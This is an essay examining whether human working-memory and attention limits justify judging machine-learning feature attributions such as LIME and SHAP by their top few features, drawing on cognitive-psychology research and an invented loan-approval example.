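# Human cognitive limits and trust in machine-learning explanations

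## The argument from limited attention and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, called features, into a prediction using rules fitted to data. In large models, nobody can follow those rules by reading them. Explainable AI is the field that builds methods for telling people why a model gave a particular output. Its most familiar product is the feature attribution, a list that scores how much each feature, such as an applicant's income or number of missed payments, contributed to one prediction. A common argument holds that people take in only the top few entries, so their trust depends on those entries, and explanation methods must above all get them right.

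*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) mentions other kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, and exemplars, which are comparable cases. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) separates local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The argument from limited attention is mostly about local feature attributions, and two methods dominate discussion of them.

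### How LIME and SHAP produce the scores

LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features switched off, and runs the original model on every copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of the features that reproduces those outputs, and it gives more say to copies that stay close to the original case. Write $f$ for the original model, $g$ for the simple one, $z$ for an altered copy, $z'$ for the record of which features are on in that copy, and $\pi(z)$ for its closeness to the case. LIME picks the $g$ that makes

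$$\sum \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

small, under the condition that at most $K$ features have a weight other than zero. The $K$ weights are the explanation. A limit on length is therefore part of the method from the start.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which divides credit among features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. SHAP starts from a baseline, the expected prediction when none of the applicant's features are known, and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed. Since that change can depend on which features are already known, SHAP averages it over every possible order. Suppose a model uses two features, missed payments and debt ratio, and has a baseline risk of 20%. Knowing only the missed payments moves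 the expected risk to 30%, knowing only the debt ratio moves it to 26%, and knowing both moves it to 44%. Missed payments add 10 points if revealed first and 18 if revealed second, so their score is 14. The debt ratio adds 6 points if revealed first and 14 if revealed second, so its score is 10. The two scores add up to 24 points, the difference between the 20% baseline and the 44% prediction.

For a set $F$ of features, with $v(S)$ the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, the general formula is

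$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee call the adding-up property local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations of this additive form, only Shapley values satisfy both it and two other conditions: an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. LIME's explanation is also additive, but its usual settings do not guarantee all three properties.

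*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness result holds only once someone has chosen how to represent a missing feature. Most models cannot run with a value missing, so "not knowing the income" has to be simulated. One can fill in incomes drawn from all applicants, or only from applicants who resemble this one in other respects, and the scores can differ. Covert and colleagues place LIME and SHAP in one family because both simulate the removal of features and measure how the output changes.

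### A loan application

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and rejects anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. The baseline is 20%. The model estimates one applicant's risk at 47%, and a SHAP-style explanation accounts for the 27-point difference.

| Feature | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Missed payments | +14 |
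| Debt ratio | +11 |
| Short credit history | +6 |
| Income | −5 |
| Short employment | +4 |
| Recent credit inquiries | +3 |
| Savings | −3 |
| Age of newest account | −2 |
| Loan amount | −2 |
| Number of accounts | +1 |
| **Sum of scores** | **+27** |
| **Baseline plus sum** | **47%** |

A plus sign means that the feature raised the estimated risk. Features are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, so the top-3 features are missed payments, debt ratio and short credit history. All three count against the applicant, but she still gets the loan. Income, the feature that counts most in her favour, ranks fourth.

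A row's importance is the size of its score, which is a claim about the model. Its prominence is how strongly it draws the reader's eye, which depends on the reader and the display. For example, an applicant who has just had a pay rise may look for income first, wherever it ranks. Much of the argument depends on the more important rows also being more prominent.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

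Research on automation distinguishes between trust, use and trustworthiness, which everyday speech can treat as the same thing. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition of trust from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. In 2004 they described trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. In short, trust is a willingness to depend. Because it is an attitude, researchers measure it by asking people, usually with a questionnaire.

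Reliance is behaviour, so a loan officer relies on the model when she acts on its output, regardless of what she would write on a questionnaire. Researchers can measure reliance by counting how often people follow a recommendation or by calculating how far they move towards it. If the officer first estimates a risk of 30%, sees the model's estimate of 47% and settles on 40%, she has moved 10 of the 17 points, which gives a "weight of advice" of about 0.6.

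Confusing trust with reliance has made the evidence harder to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, defined trust as the share of cases in which participants followed the machine's judgment, and found that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people how a university admissions algorithm worked, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that comprehension improved but trust did not change. These results do not conflict, because only the second experiment measured an attitude. In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were equally likely to rely on different decision aids even when they had rated some as more trustworthy than others.

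Later reviews support this. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes several studies in which what people reported did not match what they did. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They argue that trust scores do not measure whether people rely on a model appropriately, which means taking its advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. A study which finds that an explanation raises trust has therefore not yet shown that the explanation improves people's decisions.

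Trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties it to a "contract", a stated thing the model is supposed to do, such as predicting defaults correctly or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract states. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The paper's test is whether the trust would change if the model's real ability changed. If an officer trusts a credit model because its screens look polished, she would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is good.

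Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust requires risk, so a person with nothing to lose is not trusting anything. The loan case meets this condition for both the officer, who may approve a borrower who defaults, and the applicant, who may be refused a loan she deserves. An experiment in which participants rate their trust in a model that labels sentences, with nothing at stake, meets it less clearly.

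Some philosophers would object to applying the word "trust" to machines. They hold that only a being that understands our vulnerability can betray us, so a person can rely on a machine but not trust it. This is a strong objection to claims that machines keep faith with us, but it matters less when trust means a willingness to depend on something, which people report having towards software.

It also matters what a person trusts. Ribeiro and colleagues separated trust in a model from trust in a single prediction, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) added the question of when to trust the explanation itself, given that LIME's random sampling makes its output uncertain. In the loan case the objects are easy to tell apart:

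- A lender willing to use the model for every application trusts the model.
- An officer willing to approve this applicant on the strength of the 47% trusts one prediction.
- An applicant willing to clear her missed payments first, because the list puts them at the top, trusts the explanation.

Trusting an explanation can rightly lower a person's trust in the model it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who believed the explanation had good reason to distrust the classifier. Increasing trust in general is therefore a poor goal for an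 explanation method, although many papers state the goal in roughly those words.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument can be set out step by step.

1. People can hold and work on only a small amount of information at one time.
2. Readers of a feature attribution therefore use only its top few features.
3. Their trust forms on the basis of those features.
4. So an explanation method deserves trust only if those few features are right, stable and sufficient.

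"Right" means faithful, in that missed payments, debt ratio and credit history affect the model's output for this applicant more than the other seven features do. "Stable" means that the same three would still rank highest if her debt ratio were slightly different or if the method drew a new random sample. "Sufficient" means that these three values nearly determine the model's output, whatever the other seven are.

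Parts of the argument appear throughout the technical literature, usually in a sentence or two of motivation. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) uses the psychologist George Miller's 1956 claim that people can hold about seven items in mind to suggest that explanations should have some size limit. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that nobody could be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, and suggested that $K$ could be "as big as the user can handle", though they kept it constant in their own work. These claims concern how long an explanation should be, not how much of it a reader will use, such as three rows out of ten.

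Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) do say something of that kind in *Robust Ranking Explanations*. They write in the abstract that explanations must be robust if people are to trust models, that "most humans can only interpret the top few salient features", and that it is therefore critical to protect those features against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to scramble the explanation. They then develop a way to train models so that the top-k features keep their places. Of the requirements in premise 4, they derive only stability from human limits, though they also check faithfulness and sufficiency.

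The evidence offered for the psychological claim is thin. When the introduction repeats that human cognitive capability is limited, it cites Saaty and Ozdemir (2003), a mathematical article on why seven might mark a limit to human judgement, and no study of people reading explanations. The 2022 version of the work, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, cites the same article for the same claim. The experiments don't test the claim either, since they measure how many of the top-k features survive an attack and involve no readers. The values of $k$ are also hard to reconcile with "the top few". They are 8 for tables of personal data, 50 for handwritten digits and brain networks, and 100 for small colour photographs. A viewer may well see a hundred neighbouring pixels as a single patch, but in that case attention limits the number of patches, while the experiments count pixels.

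Chen and colleagues changed their wording in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), where they write that, given the limits of human cognition, only the top-k features are presented to users. This describes what designers do. Users who see only three of ten features will not use the other seven, but we can't infer from this what they would have done with all ten.

The argument could still be right, but each premise needs its own evidence because the premises are different kinds of claims. Premise 1 is about memory, and it could be true even of people who read a table row by row, since they can look back at the page instead of remembering it. Premise 2 is about people reading a display, and it assumes that the most important features are also the most prominent. Premise 3 is about what causes an attitude, and polished screens or a good record can produce that attitude without the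 scores.

Premise 4 is about what deserves trust, so findings about what people look at can't establish it alone. They need the further premise that an explanation should be reliable at least in the parts its readers depend on. That seems hard to deny, and it gives premise 4 some support that doesn't depend on how much people read. Even if every applicant reads all ten rows, a lender has reason to want the largest scores right, since errors there could misdescribe the model most. But the restriction to a few features would then lose its support. A wrong score for savings could also mislead an applicant who used the whole table, and a method that made only the top three scores reliable would not protect her.

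## What the limits of working memory do and do not show

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and work on at once, and premise 1 is a claim about its size. The two figures people usually quote, seven items and four, come from experiments that have little in common with reading a table of scores.

### Where seven came from

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together two kinds of experiment. In the first, which he called absolute judgement, a person is given one stimulus at a time and has to identify it from a known set. Pollack, for example, played tones of different pitch and asked listeners to identify each by a number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Miller expressed this limit in bits, where $b$ bits are enough to tell apart $2^b$ equally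 likely alternatives. The limit was about 2.5 bits, or six tones, for pitch, 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 bits for saltiness. Across all the simple scales he could find, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, with a range of 3 to 15 categories.

The second kind of experiment measures memory span. People hear a list and repeat it back, and they manage about seven items. Miller at first supposed that one limit explained both results. Seven decimal digits, at 3.3 bits each, carry about 23 bits. If memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who could repeat those digits should manage only two or three random words, at about 10 bits each. When Hayes ran the test, people recalled about five words and only about nine binary digits. Memory was therefore limited mostly by the number of items, whatever each contained. Miller called these items chunks, and he suspected that seven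 appeared in both kinds of experiment by coincidence.

What counts as one chunk depends on what a person has learned. Miller describes how Sidney Smith drilled himself to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, for example. Smith could repeat about 12 of the renamed digits. With practice, this let him repeat about 40 binary digits, because each chunk he held stood for three or more of them.

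Neither limit of seven applies easily to the loan table. The applicant doesn't have to judge the size of a score by eye, because the table prints "+14". Absolute judgement matters more for explanations of images, such as Chen and colleagues' maps, which use the saturation of red to show each pixel's importance. Miller gives 2.3 bits for brightness, or about five levels. If saturation behaves similarly, a viewer could sort isolated pixels into about five grades of importance. This limits how finely she can read the scores, but not how many pixels she can take into account. She can also do better by comparing pixels, as relative judgement is the first way around the limit that Miller lists.

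### Why later estimates are nearer four

People trying to remember a telephone number usually repeat it silently and group the digits, so a memory span of seven items partly reflects these tricks. Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that without them the limit is three to five chunks. He defined a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. In his example, someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the string "fbicbsibmirs" can remember its twelve letters as four chunks.

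An experimenter usually can't tell how someone has grouped a list. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that make grouping difficult, either by showing people a large array too briefly to rehearse or by having them repeat an irrelevant word while they memorise. He also looked for sudden changes in performance, such as the point at which people counting objects become slower and less accurate. These methods gave an average capacity of about four chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six.

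The estimate that adults can hold three to five things in mind has lasted, although psychologists still argue about what causes the limit and what to count. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, which reports on a meeting of November 2024, still gives that figure. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to find out why Cowan's model has four units and a rival model by Juan Pascual-Leone has seven. One possible reason was the time people get to look at the material. But in the task usually used with Pascual-Leone's model, long and brief presentations gave the same average capacity once the calculation allowed for the extra chances to attend during long ones.

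Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposed that the limit on working memory applies to the temporary links between items. His participants made more errors on longer word lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. If the same happens with explanations, an applicant who has put the loan table away may remember that it mentioned both income and savings but mix up their scores.

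### Holding items and handling relations

Understanding an explanation can also mean working out how its entries relate to one another. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, distinguish the number of items a person can keep active in working memory from the number of relationships between items she can keep active while reasoning. They propose that the two limits are related. They measure the second by relational complexity, the number of entities a person must relate in a single step. For example, a person must relate two numbers to decide whether 14 is larger than 11, and three people to conclude that Ann is taller than Cal because Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal.

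Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how far this goes in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. The earlier SHAP example with two features contains one, because learning about the missed payments raises the expected risk by more when the debt ratio is already known. The interaction is

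$$(44-26)-(30-20)=8 \text{ points}.$$

This is a difference between two differences. If the 8 points changed with a third feature, such as income, the interaction would be three-way, and each further variable would add another layer. The task suited the experimenters' purpose because people can't easily break it into smaller pieces, so they have to consider all the variables together.

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience of reading such data. Each problem showed bar graphs of invented data on an everyday topic, with an incomplete verbal description that participants had to complete correctly. One description was about whether people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, and whether that preference was stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction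 needed 8 bars and a four-way interaction needed 16. To separate the effect of complexity from that of quantity, the experimenters compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars and about as many words. They also compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems matched in the same way.

Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on a five-way interaction they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most a person can relate at once. A five-way interaction takes 32 bars, so the amount of material to inspect may explain part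 of the drop to chance. The matched comparisons at three and four variables are better evidence that the relations themselves are hard to process.

A later experiment with the same kind of task, *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022), found a similar decline among 86 people. Of these, 75 gave two correct answers on paired two-way problems and 65 did so on three-way problems. In the harder comparison, 63 gave two correct answers on paired three-way problems and 50 did so on four-way problems. More than half could still relate four variables, so performance declines gradually up to that point.

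Saaty and Ozdemir (2003), which Chen and colleagues cite for the limits of human cognition, concerns yet another task. A person making a decision compares options two at a time and states how many times more important one is than the other. Her judgements are consistent if they multiply correctly. For example, if A is twice as important as B, and B is three times as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C. Real judgements are rarely fully consistent. Saaty and Ozdemir argued mathematically that with up to about seven options, a bad comparison stands out enough for the person to find and correct it. With more options, each comparison contributes too little to the overall inconsistency for her to tell which one to change.

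The number of factors could matter to a loan officer who had to rank them herself, since ten factors make 45 pairs to compare and seven make only 21. But an applicant reading the loan table doesn't have to make these comparisons, because SHAP has already put all ten scores on one scale. The mathematics does not show how many of those scores she can read.

### When the explanation stays on the screen

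Cowan's limit of about four chunks can't show that readers use only four rows of a visible table. Readers don't have to memorise an explanation, because they can look again if they forget the score for savings. Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can report a few and then look back for more.

The objection succeeds against a limit on storage, but people must still combine the rows. Comparing two scores, adding several or asking how one affects another requires a person to have the relevant quantities in mind at once. Cowan also excluded tasks in which people must store intermediate results while they process new material, and noted that such tasks can be hard with only three items. The 2005 experiment is even better evidence, because participants failed at five variables even though they could look back at the descriptions and accompanying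 graphs. They also had more practice reading such data than most loan applicants have.

That experiment used problems chosen because they are hard to divide into steps, but many everyday tasks can be divided. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, describe one four-term relation as a "soft" limit and give two ways of staying within it, segmentation and conceptual chunking. Segmentation means doing a task as a series of smaller steps. Conceptual chunking means treating a relation as a single quantity, such as speed, which combines distance and time in one number.

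A drawback of chunking is that a person who thinks only about the combined quantity can't see how its parts are related. Suppose the lender calculates the debt ratio as debt divided by income. An officer can then consider debt and income together by looking at a single row. But if she treats that row as one fact, she may not notice that a pay rise would change both the debt ratio and the separate row for income.

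A display can also reduce the demand on working memory. *Flexibility in data interpretation* (2013) points out that a graph can show a relation as one visual feature. For example, the gap between the tops of two bars shows the difference between their values, and a reader may see the gap without first reading both numbers. A table probably offers no such shortcut, so the same ten scores could demand more of working memory as a column of numbers than as a bar chart.

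### Three tasks with the loan table

The simplest task is to find the largest score. The loan table is sorted by size, so the applicant only has to read the first row. If the rows were in random order, she could go down the list and remember the largest score so far, replacing it whenever she found a larger one. She would never compare more than two numbers at once. A list of a hundred features would take longer and give her more chances to make a mistake, but it would require no more working memory at any moment.

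Adding up all ten signed scores is harder, but she can do it in steps. The running total goes 14, 25, 31, 26, 30, 33, 30, 28, 26, 27. At each step she relates the old total, the next score and the new total, while remembering her place and watching the signs. She may well make a mistake somewhere in the nine calculations, but that would be a failure of care or patience, since no step requires her to hold all ten scores in mind at once. The table also prints the sum, so she doesn't need to calculate it.

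Judging whether missed payments and the debt ratio interact is a different problem, because the scores don't contain the answer. The model in the two-feature example has an interaction of 8 points. Suppose a second model has the same baseline, but knowing about the missed payments always adds 14 points and knowing the debt ratio always adds 10. This model has no interaction, yet it makes the same prediction and SHAP gives it the same two scores. Even a reader with a perfect memory could not use the list of scores to tell the two models apart.

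To find the interaction between two features, she would need the expected risk with neither feature known, with each known alone, and with both known. She could then do two subtractions and compare the results. An interaction among four features could require sixteen such figures and the kind of reasoning at which experienced participants began to struggle. Adding features soon makes this task unmanageable, whereas it only lengthens the list when she is looking for the largest score.

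Premise 1 is therefore true as a claim about simultaneous processing. People can hold only a few chunks at once, and relating about four variables in one step is near the limit even for practised readers. But this doesn't set a fixed number of features for an explanation. A loan officer may treat a short credit history and a small number of accounts as one familiar problem, a "thin file", while an applicant sees two unrelated facts. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys research on logically rigorous explanations. Researchers in this field have sometimes adopted seven plus or minus two as a size limit, but Miller's experiments don't justify that number for every reader and task. Experiments that vary how many features people see are a more direct guide to how long an explanation should be.

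The step to premise 2 also needs evidence about what people do when a task is too much for them. In the University of Queensland release, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving out some aspects. Premise 2 is a similar claim about readers of explanations. But his experiment measured accuracy, speed and confidence, so it can't show which variables people drop or whether they keep the most important ones.

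## Why people judge from a few cues

People often judge from only a few cues even when they could handle more. A cue is any piece of information that someone can use in a judgement, so each row of the loan table is a cue. Apart from the limits of working memory, the likely reasons are that looking things up takes effort, some cues stand out more than others, and people who explain an event usually name only one or two of its causes. Any of these could lead a reader to use only three of the ten rows, but which three she uses may depend on the reason.

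### Saving effort

Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people with limited time and knowledge set a standard and take the first option that meets it, rather than searching for the best one. He called this satisficing. For example, a family looking for a flat might set a maximum rent and commute, then take the first flat within both limits.

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) examined how cues can be used to decide which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One cue is whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. When only one of two large German cities has such a team, that city is the larger in 87% of cases. They call this figure the cue's validity.

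Under their take-the-best rule, someone who has heard of only one of the two cities chooses that one. If she has heard of both, she goes through the cues from most to least valid until she reaches one on which she can say "yes" for one city and not for the other. She chooses the city with the "yes" and ignores the remaining cues. Their worked example uses two cities, A and B, and made-up validities.

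| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Heard of it | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Cue 1 | 0.90 | yes | no |
| Cue 2 | 0.80 | unknown | yes |
| Cue 3 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Cue 4 | 0.60 | unknown | no |
| Cue 5 | 0.51 | unknown | unknown |

She has heard of both cities, so she moves on to cue 1, which favours A, and chooses A without checking the other cues. Someone using a weighted sum would add up the validities of all the "yes" answers. City A gets 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and city B gets 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3, so he chooses B. But if he also subtracts the validity of each "no", A falls to 1.0 and B to 0.8, and he chooses A. Two people can use every cue and still disagree because they treat missing information differently.

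Gigerenzer and Goldstein then simulated people who knew varying amounts about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and tested them on every possible pair. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best and the weighted sum of "yes" answers were each right 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression, which used the real populations to set its weights, was right 65.7% of the time. With take-the-best, the simulated people looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible cue values per choice. The weighted sum that subtracts "no" answers was right 62.3% of the time, and did worse only because it sometimes led them to choose a city they had never heard of.

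Ignoring cues costs nothing when the remaining ones can't change the answer. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue on which two cities differ has a weight of 4, the cues below it can add at most 3 to the other side. Take-the-best and the weighted sum will always agree if every weight is larger than all the later weights together:

$$w_k > \sum_{i>k} w_i .$$

Judging from a few cues also loses little accuracy when the cues tend to agree, because the later ones then mostly repeat the information in the first.

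The loan table doesn't meet the condition on weights, because its largest score is 14 points and the next two add up to 17. A reader who started from the 20% baseline and stopped after three rows would arrive at 51%, just above the lender's limit, and would expect a rejection. The fourth row, income, brings the total down to 46%, and the other six rows move it by only one point. It's therefore safe to stop after four rows in this case, but a reader can't know that in advance.

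The simulation shows how well the rule works, but not how often people use it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also designed the rule for what they call inference from memory, where a person has to retrieve each cue from her own knowledge. A loan officer with the table in front of her is making an inference "from givens", and only has to glance at another row to read it. Saving effort is therefore a better reason to expect people to read selectively when there are a hundred rows than when there are ten.

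### Working out which cues someone used

Researchers usually infer which cues a person used from her judgements. They give her many cases, record her judgement of each, and fit a regression, an equation that predicts her judgements from the cues. For case $n$ with cues $c_{1n}$ to $c_{mn}$, the predicted judgement is

$$\hat{J}_n=b_0+b_1c_{1n}+b_2c_{2n}+\dots+b_mc_{mn}.$$

When all the cues are on a common scale, a large coefficient $b$ means that the officer's judgement changed a lot when that cue changed. If her estimates for 200 applicants rise steeply with missed payments and hardly at all with loan amount, the researcher concludes that she relied on missed payments and mostly ignored loan amount. Psychologists call this method policy capturing. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviews it among several regression approaches to judgement.

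Regression can undercount or overcount the cues a person uses. Applicants with low incomes often have high debt ratios, so a loan officer who looks at both may appear to use only one. An officer who follows take-the-best decides each case on a single cue, but she may appear to combine several because missed payments settle some cases and income settles others.

The coefficients can also be imprecise. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) compared human judges with linear models and argued that even models with random weights did better. Later work attributed such results to the fact that a weighted sum predicts about equally well with many different weights, provided that each has the right sign. Imprecise coefficients may therefore be good enough to predict defaults, but they make it hard for a researcher to identify an officer's priorities, since two officers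 with quite different priorities may produce almost the same estimates.

Regression studies have often found that even experts use only a few cues, and some researchers took this as a sign of the experts' limitations. James Shanteau disagreed in 1992, arguing that experts differ from novices in which cues they use, not how many. In one study he discussed, professional auditors and students used similar numbers of cues to decide whether an error in a company's accounts was serious enough to matter, but the professionals gave far more weight to the error's effect on net income.

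If Shanteau is right, the number of rows a loan officer uses is a poor guide to the quality of her judgement. An experienced officer might use only missed payments and debt ratio because she has learned that the other rows rarely matter. But researchers have to test her accuracy before they call her selection skilful. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their performance.

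### When more cues raise only confidence

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how confident they were. Each question had five options, so guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. Between the first instalment and the last, average accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

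Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a similar study of eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. Each chose the 5 variables he would most want from a list of 88 about the horses' past performance, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. He then predicted past races with each amount of information. According to *Additional information*, a text on decision-making that summarises the results, the handicappers picked the winner of ten-horse races 17% of the time with five variables, and expected to be right 19% of the time. With 40 variables, they were still right 17% of the time but expected to be right more than 30% of the time.

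According to the passage from Slovic's talk quoted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), three of the eight handicappers became less accurate as they got more information, two improved and three stayed about the same, though all eight became more confident. Slovic also had them judge races a second time, and their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more variables.

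That last result makes it unlikely that the handicappers ignored everything beyond their five favourite variables. If they had, their rankings should have been as consistent with 40 variables as with 5. They seem to have used the extra information, but not in the same way each time. This counts against premise 2, that readers use only the top few features. A loan officer shown ten rows might let savings affect one decision and loan amount the next, and feel more confident in both decisions without being more accurate.

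*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three later studies in which extra information also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the information they are given. But in a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of forecasters became more accurate as information came in, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. The forecasters were following events as they unfolded, so later information was often better than what they had before, whereas the handicappers got further variables they had already rated as less useful.

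### Noticing what stands out

A cue can also be salient, meaning that it stands out, because of its position, colour or novelty, whatever its value as evidence. In 1975 Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske had observers sit around two people having a conversation. Some faced one speaker, some faced the other, and some could see both equally well. Observers who faced one speaker thought that person had done more to set the tone and direct the conversation, while those who could see both gave them about equal credit. Everyone heard the same words, so the difference came from where they sat.

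Human-factors researchers have found that automated cues can have a similar effect. In experiments Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens reported in 2001, people searched simulated terrain for military targets while a display marked some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to miss an unexpected target that the display had not marked. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in such errors. They found that experts made the errors as well as beginners, and that training and instructions could not prevent people from giving an automated aid's advice too much weight.

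A feature attribution resembles such a display because it marks only some of the facts about a case. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of these attributions at a European public employment service between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors there judged whether newly unemployed people were likely to stay out of work for a year or more. All of them saw a model's assessment of the risk as low, medium or high. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features that SHAP had selected, while 77 at three other centres saw no explanation.

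A college education was the feature that caused trouble. Wan and colleagues regressed the model's predictions on the jobseekers' features and found that the model associated college with a higher risk. They ran the same regression on the changes that counsellors in the comparison group made to the model's assessments, and found that these counsellors tended to lower the risk for graduates. When the model predicted long-term unemployment and the explanation listed college education, counsellors who saw the explanation made less accurate decisions. Explanations lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points when college was not among the six features, and by a further 10.4 points when it was. Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors overruled the model.

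Wan and colleagues think that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the disagreement over college and away from other relevant features. This fits the results, but they did not record where the counsellors looked. A counsellor could have read all six features carefully and rejected the prediction because one of the reasons seemed wrong to her. They also assigned whole job centres to each condition, and there were only six centres, so a local difference in how staff treated graduates could account for part of the effect.

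Even so, the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that the most important features are also the most prominent. The screen showed the six features that mattered most to the model. If college stood out among them, it was because it contradicted what counsellors already believed, and it could have stood out for that reason even if the model ranked it sixth.

### Explaining by a few causes

People are also selective when they explain things to one another. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reviews work by philosophers and psychologists on everyday explanation and draws lessons for explainable AI. Miller concludes that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly endless list, and certain biases influence the choice.

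The choice also depends on what people compare the event with. Miller argues that someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if she doesn't name the alternative. He calls the alternative a foil. The foil determines which rows of the loan table are relevant:

- If the applicant asks why her risk is 47% and not the baseline 20%, the main answer is her missed payments.
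- If she asks why she was approved and not rejected, the answer is her income. Taken at face value, its score of −5 kept her below the 50% limit.
- If she asks why her risk is higher than that of her sister, who has missed as many payments, the answer might be her debt ratio.

A list sorted by absolute SHAP score ranks features by how much they move the prediction from the baseline. An applicant who wants to know why she got the loan needs the feature in the fourth row, so the top three don't help her. She may still want only one or two causes, as Miller says, but the method can't select them until her question is specified.

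Some of this selectivity may come from a preference for simple explanations. In experiments that Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people read about a patient whose two symptoms could come from one disease or from two separate diseases. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. They often chose it even when they had information that made two diseases more likely, and some of them then overestimated how common the single disease was. They needed disproportionately strong evidence to change their minds, but they accepted two diseases when the evidence clearly favoured that explanation.

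Lombrozo's participants chose between explanations that covered the same symptoms, so the simpler one left nothing out. Outside the laboratory, competing explanations seldom cover the same facts. In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate real explanations, many of them from an internet forum where users explain difficult subjects in plain language. Simpler explanations did not get higher ratings, and people preferred explanations that named more causes. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In 2020, Jeffrey Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people prefer an explanation to be about as complex as what it explains.

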